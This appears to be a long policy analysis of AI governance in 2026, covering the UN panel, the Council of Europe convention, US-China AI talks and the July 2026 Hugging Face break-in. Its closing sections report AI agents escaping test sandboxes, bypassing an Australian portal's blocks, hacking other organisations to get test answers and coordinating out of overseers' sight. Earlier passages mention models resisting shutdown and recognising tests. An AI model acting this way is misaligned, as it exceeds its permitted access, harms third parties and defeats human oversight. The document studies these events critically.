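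The panel must publish one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can report that a safeguard often fails, for example, but may not tell governments to require a better one. It reviews existing research and has no right to inspect a company or test a model.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political part of the arrangement. Governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing conference. The panel presents its annual report there. Two co-chairs then write a summary of the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a text, but they also make no commitments.

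The second Dialogue, in May 2027, is supposed to go a little further. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Both bodies are also less secure because the UN has to support them from existing resources and voluntary donations.

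### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report, a preliminary one, in July 2026, less than five months after the panel was appointed. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. A government that acts on foresight therefore has to accept weaker evidence than one that waits for a crisis.

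According to the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary codes, and found that few measure whether they work. It also warned that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising tests.

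At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development. The Dialogue had no power to change that, but it gave governments a shared report to discuss and a date for their next meeting.

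### A brief on misaligned agents

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intend. The brief examines the episode in which OpenAI's agents got out of their tests and broke into Hugging Face. The preliminary report's list of subjects for future briefs included the environment, child safety and financial markets but not agents, so the panel evidently chose the subject because of the break-in.

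The mandate allowed the panel to respond quickly. The panel already had its members, a secretariat and permission to publish on any subject within its remit, and the preliminary report had discussed the difficulty of controlling agents. The panel published the brief about two months after the break-in. The UN had taken almost seventeen months after the Compact to appoint the panel's members. If governments had started to create a scientific panel only after the break-in, it would probably not have reported before 2028.

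Bengio said in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. According to the panel, the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

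The panel also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, and that failures can cross borders. This is a strong argument for international incident reporting, but the panel's mandate stopped it from recommending it. The brief instead reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The panel cannot investigate incidents itself, so it relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research organisation METR and wider research.

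In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical puzzle. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the obvious remedy is to hold the company liable. They also criticise the panel for choosing this case and for reading human motives into the agents' messages. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from hostility to the UN's involvement. The objection is partly fair, though the brief does discuss liability and attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and access. The dispute also shows how hard it is for the panel to stay non-prescriptive, because describing a cause favours some remedies over others.

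The brief came out as world leaders arrived for the General Assembly. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements that week, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief probably changed few positions, since the 22 leaders published their call for control of frontier AI the same day and must have agreed on it beforehand. The brief's main contribution was a shared account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI or any government.

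### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe created a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and negotiations began in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. The negotiators were responding to gradual problems, such as biased decisions by public agencies and threats to elections, rather than to a crisis.

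The convention requires each party to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must identify and reduce risks, with stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe. They must also protect democratic institutions, require transparency and give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights. Each government chooses its own laws for doing this.

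These duties apply fully to public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including frontier model developers in most of their business, a government can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report from the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, describes the same division.

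The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI:

| Area | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| National security | A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, but they must respect international law and democratic institutions |
| National defence | Entirely outside the convention |
| Research and development | Exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

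Much of the concern about frontier AI involves security. A state that builds a model for cyberattacks could invoke the first or second exemption. The third covers most of the period in which a company trains a model and first discovers what it can do. A test that lets agents into another organisation's computers might fall under the exception for testing, but only if the intrusion threatened rights or democracy, which governments could dispute for a long time.

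The convention also has no legal force yet. According to Eunews, it takes effect after five signatories, including three of the Council's member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In September the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified it, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Four more ratifications were needed at that point, so the convention cannot take effect before January 2027.

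Governments have been much more willing to sign than to ratify. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Armenia and Albania signed in 2026. Portfolio relays an explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" and argues that a government gains a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as it signs. Ratification brings little further credit, and it requires legal reviews and often a vote in parliament. It would also create a conference of the parties to monitor how governments apply the convention. Even without ratifying, signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

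By contrast, the notification convention that followed Chernobyl needed only three states to join before it took effect, and they could do so by signature alone. Governments presumably accepted these terms because they were in a hurry, and nobody has been in a similar hurry over the AI convention. On this point, the comparison supports the crisis view.

The EU's AI Act places much firmer duties on frontier developers. Its rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 without specific duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators added those duties in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. As with the UN panel's brief, officials were able to respond to a shock through a process that was already under way.

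### China's proposed organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race. The organisation is meant to help countries coordinate their AI development, rules and technical standards, and to widen access to AI in poorer countries. China suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), to which many Chinese institutions and companies contributed, presents the proposal as part of China's contribution to global governance while calling for a system centred on the UN.

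It is unclear how many countries have joined or what legal form the organisation has. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, but it did not connect these partnerships with the organisation, so 28 is not a count of its members. The proposal was planned rather than forced by a crisis, but rivalry with the United States seems to have mattered at least as much as foresight about risk. The organisation's stated purpose includes no limits on what Chinese or American companies can build.

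### Did planning constrain frontier AI?

In both cases the shock was a demonstration, the release of ChatGPT. Work on the Compact and the convention had already begun, so the shock cannot explain why they exist. It probably did change the UN's plan, because drafters added the proposal for a permanent scientific panel to the Compact only in 2024. There is less evidence that it influenced the convention. The UN adopted resolution 79/325 almost three years after ChatGPT's release, which is too slow for a policy window. The schedule of summits and drafts explains the timing better.

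The processes have attracted wide membership, and the panel has already lasted long enough to prove useful. But neither the UN nor the Council of Europe has set a capability threshold, required testing before a model is released, or given anyone the power to stop a model's development. The only binding text is not in force, and its exemptions cover much of the work that worries safety researchers.

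Defenders of the panel reply that this was never its job, and that governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on limits. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". According to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, Bengio and Ressa call the preliminary report a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Fudan University (2026) makes a similar case from China and adds that the Dialogue lets all 193 UN members speak on equal terms.

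This is a reasonable answer, since Wilkinson and colleagues list the lack of shared facts among their barriers to a treaty. There is also a need for it, since Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The history of climate policy suggests that scientific agreement can help produce a treaty but does much less to produce strict limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990 and governments adopted a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades. The ozone panels achieved more, partly because the Montreal Protocol already contained limits that governments could tighten. The AI panel has no such limits to report on.

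Guterres has welcomed the idea of going further than the existing panel and Dialogue. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that he drew attention to the 22 leaders' proposal for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The panel and Dialogue can do none of these things. Governments could raise the proposal in the consultations around the 2027 Dialogue, but the United States told the Security Council in September that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

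## The United States and China: talks that lapsed and resumed

While the United States was resisting global rules for AI, it was negotiating about AI directly with China. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an understanding between the two governments could matter more than a declaration with 80 signatures. They held one official round of AI talks in 2024, let the talks lapse and resumed them in 2026. It is hard to tell why they resumed, because a capability shock, a trade deadline and a series of presidential visits all came within a few months.

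### One meeting in Geneva

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. No incident had forced either government to attend, so the meeting resulted from planning, although ChatGPT had helped put AI on the leaders' agenda.

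In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2026) recounts that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, gives a similar account and adds that some Americans complained privately about the lack of serious discussion of frontier AI. A few months after the talks, the United States left China out of the San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes.

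On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Another newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement, while Singer thinks Geneva made no meaningful progress. It was the two governments' first such statement, but it came six months after Geneva and required little of them. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and the Lima text had no means of checking compliance.

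Donald Trump returned to office two months later. According to Geopolitechs, some people expected him to revive the dialogue, but his administration showed little interest and concentrated on chips. Experts and companies from the two countries kept meeting unofficially. No date had been set for another round of official talks, so the new administration could let them lapse without cancelling anything.

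### Three presidential meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the coming talks among the trip's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. But the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and Iran without mentioning AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2026), the White House presented the visit as a trade reset, while the Chinese government presented it as the start of several years of "strategic stability".

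Xi visited Washington in September, and on 26 September both governments published statements on what they had agreed about AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a report by AFP, quotes two commitments from the Chinese foreign ministry. One was to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and the other was a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the "next exchange" due in November. The word "next" suggests that officials had already held at least one exchange. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports a related promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

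The White House described the AI commitments in similar terms but called the technology "SI", for super intelligence. It said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese ministry continued to use "AI".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, and the only new agreement it lists is to prepare an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

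American officials described a more productive meeting. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

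| Meeting | Chinese government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to establish a government dialogue on AI | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet; Bessent spoke of coming talks |
| Washington, September | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with an exchange in November | Much the same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for cooperation on safety risks and human control | "Joint guardrails", announced by Trump; humans in military decisions, announced by Bessent |

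The September commitments are the firmest, because both governments put them in writing. The two November announcements depend on American officials' remarks. Xi's call for human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it doesn't confirm an agreement about armed forces.

Bessent also described that agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An AI system that chose a target for a single drone would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Both versions are looser than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which called for human control. An officer who took two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be involved in the decision but have little control over it. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed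 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

The Shenzhen meetings were also a chance to extend the Lima statement. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested that the United States and China bring other nuclear powers, including Russia, into their agreement on human control. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and in a joint declaration the three promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) summarises the declaration in full.

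### Claude Mythos

A common explanation for the return to talks is Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and could figure out how to combine them into a working attack. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uncovered weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. Anthropic gave access only to its own staff, some trusted partners and vetted security researchers, because the owners of the affected software had not yet fixed most of the flaws.

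This was a capability shock, because the model had shown what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a similar system but had not caused serious harm. Some governments treated it as urgent anyway. According to Geopolitechs, Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to all operators of critical infrastructure asking their boards to reconsider the threat from AI. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and told the financial sector to prepare.

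Geopolitechs suggests three ways in which Mythos could have made the United States want an agreement with China. If the US government began reviewing such models before release, American companies would lose time unless Chinese companies faced similar reviews. If it tried to keep the models away from criminals and terrorists, those groups could turn to Chinese models of similar ability. The United States might also want both governments to rule out certain uses, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure. All three depend on Chinese companies catching up soon. The article cites estimates that put China's best models six to twelve months behind.

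Some of what officials and experts said fits this explanation. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, a concern that Mythos had made urgent. On the eve of Trump's visit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-known foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of rapid progress. It argued that only the United States and China had the means to lead other countries towards effective rules.

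But the argument in Geopolitechs rests largely on the order of events, and the article, published before the Beijing summit, says only that Mythos "may be" having this effect. The Treasury's leading role is ambiguous too. Bessent might have led the AI talks because his department is responsible for the stability of American banks, which Mythos seemed to threaten, or because he was a central figure in trade policy towards China.

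### The trade truce, the American lead and earlier preparation

The two governments had ended a damaging trade war only a few months earlier. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, the White House announced that China would remove its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and stop retaliating against American chip companies (*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025). The truce was to last a year. In June, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, found that both sides had made keeping the truce their priority in Beijing. Asia Times (2026) reported that China's commitments there on American soybeans, energy and aircraft gave both governments a basis for steadier relations.

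The tariff truce is a good explanation for the number of meetings. It had an end date, so the presidents had to keep returning to it, and in September they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. In this way it resembled a review clause, though for tariffs rather than AI. The truce is a much weaker explanation for why AI was on the agenda, because it had been in force for months before the American government showed any public interest in reviving the AI dialogue. It did not require AI talks, but it probably made them possible, since the two governments would have struggled to start them during a tariff war.

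Another explanation is that the United States felt secure enough to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead over China "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. This explanation fits Trump's remark on 20 November that the United States was first in super intelligence and China second, as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same report, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

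Chan's explanation is in tension with the one in Geopolitechs, which stresses how small the American lead had become. Some Chinese observers see a pattern in which the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when it is large. The two views can be reconciled, because a lead of several months may be large enough to reassure a president but small enough to worry his security advisers. However, if both a large lead and a small one can explain talks, the size of the lead is little help in predicting when they will happen. American companies were also ahead in 2025, and the administration didn't seek a safety dialogue then.

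Preparation by experts helps to explain what the talks covered. In the week of the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects instead, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar list and added that China would not accept being absorbed into rules that the United States had written alone. Four months later, the presidents' agreement included an incident channel. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, an exchange that Singer had recommended in May.

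The technical gap had also narrowed. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had described the lab's results as similar to his company's. In 2024, the Chinese delegation had not wanted to discuss these risks in detail with American officials. By 2026, both countries had specialists who could compare results, although their governments still had to send them to the talks.

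### What the dates rule out

In November 2025 Trump accepted an invitation to Beijing, so Mythos did not cause the visit. Chinese interest in AI talks also predated Mythos. In its account of the October 2025 meeting in South Korea, China named AI as a possible area of cooperation. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the official dialogue to resume. At a security conference in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

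The American position changed later. On 24 April, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the summit agenda, including safety and threats from non-state actors. If Mythos made the difference, it probably did so by making the American government willing to hold talks that China was already willing to hold. Alternatively, officials may have set the agenda in April because the summit was approaching, and would have included AI anyway. Drafts of the American agenda from before the announcement could resolve the question. Without them, Mythos remains the best explanation for the change, mainly because the other three causes had been present for months without producing talks.

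OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face break-in cannot have started the planning for the September round of AI talks. Reuters reported the plans on 21 July, the same day as the disclosure. The presidents had agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, and Trump had already invited Xi to the White House for 24 September.

The break-in may have affected what the planned meeting produced. In May, Bessent publicly emphasised stopping models from spreading, while the September text promised a channel for incidents. The break-in showed why such a channel could be useful, since a company's AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without any government ordering an attack. Xiao had warned before the break-in that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, specialists had a proposal ready when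 an event made it more attractive. But no published draft shows whether the channel entered the negotiations before or after July.

Growing technology outages in the United States may also have had an influence in November. NPR reported that Trump announced the joint guardrails while facing political trouble over the outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages persuaded him, actual harm contributed to the latest promise, but the report doesn't establish a connection.

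Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that rapid, binding and international rules might need a crisis. None of these promises meets that standard. A demonstration and a convenient schedule led the two governments to resume talks within weeks. By the grades of renewal, May was a return to meeting and September was a small step towards strengthening, which still depends on whether the channel opens.

### An incident channel and the hotline of 1963

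At the end of November 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was working. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned neither the channel nor whether the AI dialogue due that month had taken place. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether the agreement defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, a computer intrusion and a market crash might each qualify as incidents, but they would require different officials. Progress has been slow outside AI too. The presidents chartered a Board of Trade in May, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, it did not meet until 13 November.

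Many reports call the planned channel a hotline, after the link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. That link is a strong example for the crisis view. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Specialists had proposed a direct line before the crisis, and the two governments had discussed ways to prevent accidental war, but the governments did not sign an agreement to set up the link until 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis.

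The 1963 agreement was short and practical. An annex specified the cable route from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the teleprinters each side would supply. The leaders would send text because a hurried conversation through interpreters could cause misunderstandings. The line opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing. The two governments used it to explain their intentions during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, and in 1971 they agreed to add satellite links.

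By early December 2026, ten weeks had also passed since the Washington statements. That delay is not a failure, but the American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the equipment before they signed, whereas the public commitment on AI is one sentence long.

Governments would also find it harder to explain an AI incident than a nuclear one over a hotline. In 1963 the American and Soviet leaders each commanded the weapons that the other feared, so a truthful message could establish what was happening. But a private company might be running an AI system, and its government might learn of a problem from the victim. An official asked about the incident would first have to find the company, obtain its records and understand what its agents had done. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says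 it is unclear how either government could prove that an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

A telephone link also helps only if both sides are willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had such a link. The promised memorandum on military crisis communications could make such refusals less likely, especially if it covers incidents that involve AI.

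### Chips and Pax Silica

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. It took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Chinese AI companies had been renting computing power in data centres outside China, which let them use Nvidia chips they could not import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for such chips. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the magazine Caixin (translated by Sinocism) that losing these data centres would leave China's AI industry in a precarious position.

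China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the chip rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the Chinese government did not publicly raise the rule at the Shenzhen meeting or make AI safety talks conditional on its removal. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials spent much of the dialogue complaining about American restrictions. One possible reason for the difference, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, is that the Chinese government sees a good relationship with Trump as its best chance of preventing further controls.

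The two policies may still conflict. Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that safety proposals are sincere while the United States keeps tightening those controls. They also worry that joint testing would let American intelligence study Chinese models, but safety promises would be hard to verify without inspection. Some doubt that an American commitment would survive the next change of government, and the lapse in talks after 2024 gives them reason to.

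American cooperation with other countries on AI has meanwhile centred on supply chains. In December 2025 the United States and partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore launched the Pax Silica declaration. Its signatories intend to cooperate on the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI requires, and to depend less on suppliers they do not trust. India joined in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. China is not a member, and much of the initiative is about relying less on China.

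Pax Silica also followed a shock. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Governments that had worried for years about depending on Chinese minerals then saw how quickly supplies could shrink. The declaration is not binding either, but it gives its members things they already want, such as investment and secure supplies. Under an agreement on AI safety, governments mostly accept restraint, and the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

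Trump has consistently accepted talks with China, the one rival whose models worry him, and supply arrangements with partners, while opposing global regulation of AI. He told APEC leaders of that opposition on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Of these policies, the chip controls have the most legal force. A company that ignores the November rule can face penalties, but neither government faces any consequence if the incident channel never opens.

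The next scheduled chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They will also have to discuss the trade truce, which expires less than a month later.

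## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the argument that crises renew cooperation. Researchers had warned for years that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, and now several had done so against a real company, two months before world leaders met at the United Nations. But the damage was small, so the case is better evidence of how governments react to a scare than to a disaster.

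### What happened in July

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI system working on its own had entered its infrastructure. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* in TIME, reports that the company went to the local police before it knew whose system it was. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the break-in came from its own models. OpenAI had been testing internally how well the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

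Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the recovered records contain about 17,600 actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days. The Center on International Cooperation, citing the UN scientific panel's brief, adds that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

The harm was limited. According to Paubox, an email security company, Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a small set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. It called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" and brought in outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

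The break-in therefore falls between a capability shock and a crisis. It did some harm, unlike the announcement of Claude Mythos in April, but no government had to take emergency measures. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That is a reason to take the event seriously, but officials who want to act on it still have to base their case on harm that might have happened.

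### The disclosures that followed

The break-in was one of several similar incidents. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". On 20 July OpenAI had reported shutting down a different internal system after it escaped its sandbox, a software environment meant to keep a program contained. In April Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

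On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that his government had also been a victim. According to the transcript of his remarks in New York, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when the Australian health system's statistics portal blocked it several times. The model found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Officials did not believe it had reached anyone's personal information.

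OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, exactly twelve weeks later, by emailing a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal took five more days to tell the national cybersecurity centre, and Albanese heard about it only on the weekend before the General Assembly's main debate. He called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese* quotes a company spokesman as saying that OpenAI noticed the activity in August, during a broad review of what its models had done.

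The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Lần đầu tiên phát hiện AI tự ý tấn công* reports that three other Australian public bodies may have been affected, including Victoria's health agency. Within days, news also emerged that agents had entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese took this as further proof that AI needed international restraint.

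The Australian government learned of the intrusion because the company responsible chose to look for it and then to report it. The government had no warning comparable to the fallout that revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries.

### Lost control, or a badly run test?

Many people called the break-in a warning shot. Theo Bearman, a former British AI official now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Common Dreams that it was a "quintessential" one. Lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI also called it a warning shot on 3 September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They thought the important fact was that the agents had chosen to attack, and they worried that if researchers cannot reliably stop their models from going rogue, much of the digital infrastructure society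 relies on is at risk.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, objects to that language. She argues that words such as "rogue" obscure that the reward was faulty and that OpenAI had set the task and given its models the means to pursue it. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never fully sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw OpenAI's talk of an unprecedented event as an attempt to blame its AI for decisions that its executives and engineers had made.

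The disagreement matters because it affects who needs to respond. If the problem was a careless test, the United States could deal with most of it alone, since both companies are based there. Police could investigate a computer crime, courts could award damages, and legislators could set rules for testing. If the problem is that current training produces agents that will break rules to reach a goal, then every developer has it, including those in China, and one country's rules won't be enough.

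Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch said that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws on AI and hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

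The facts fit both descriptions. OpenAI concluded in its later technical report that safeguards it already used in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This supports Khlaaf's description, because the test lacked a known precaution. But although weak containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, it doesn't explain why they tried to.

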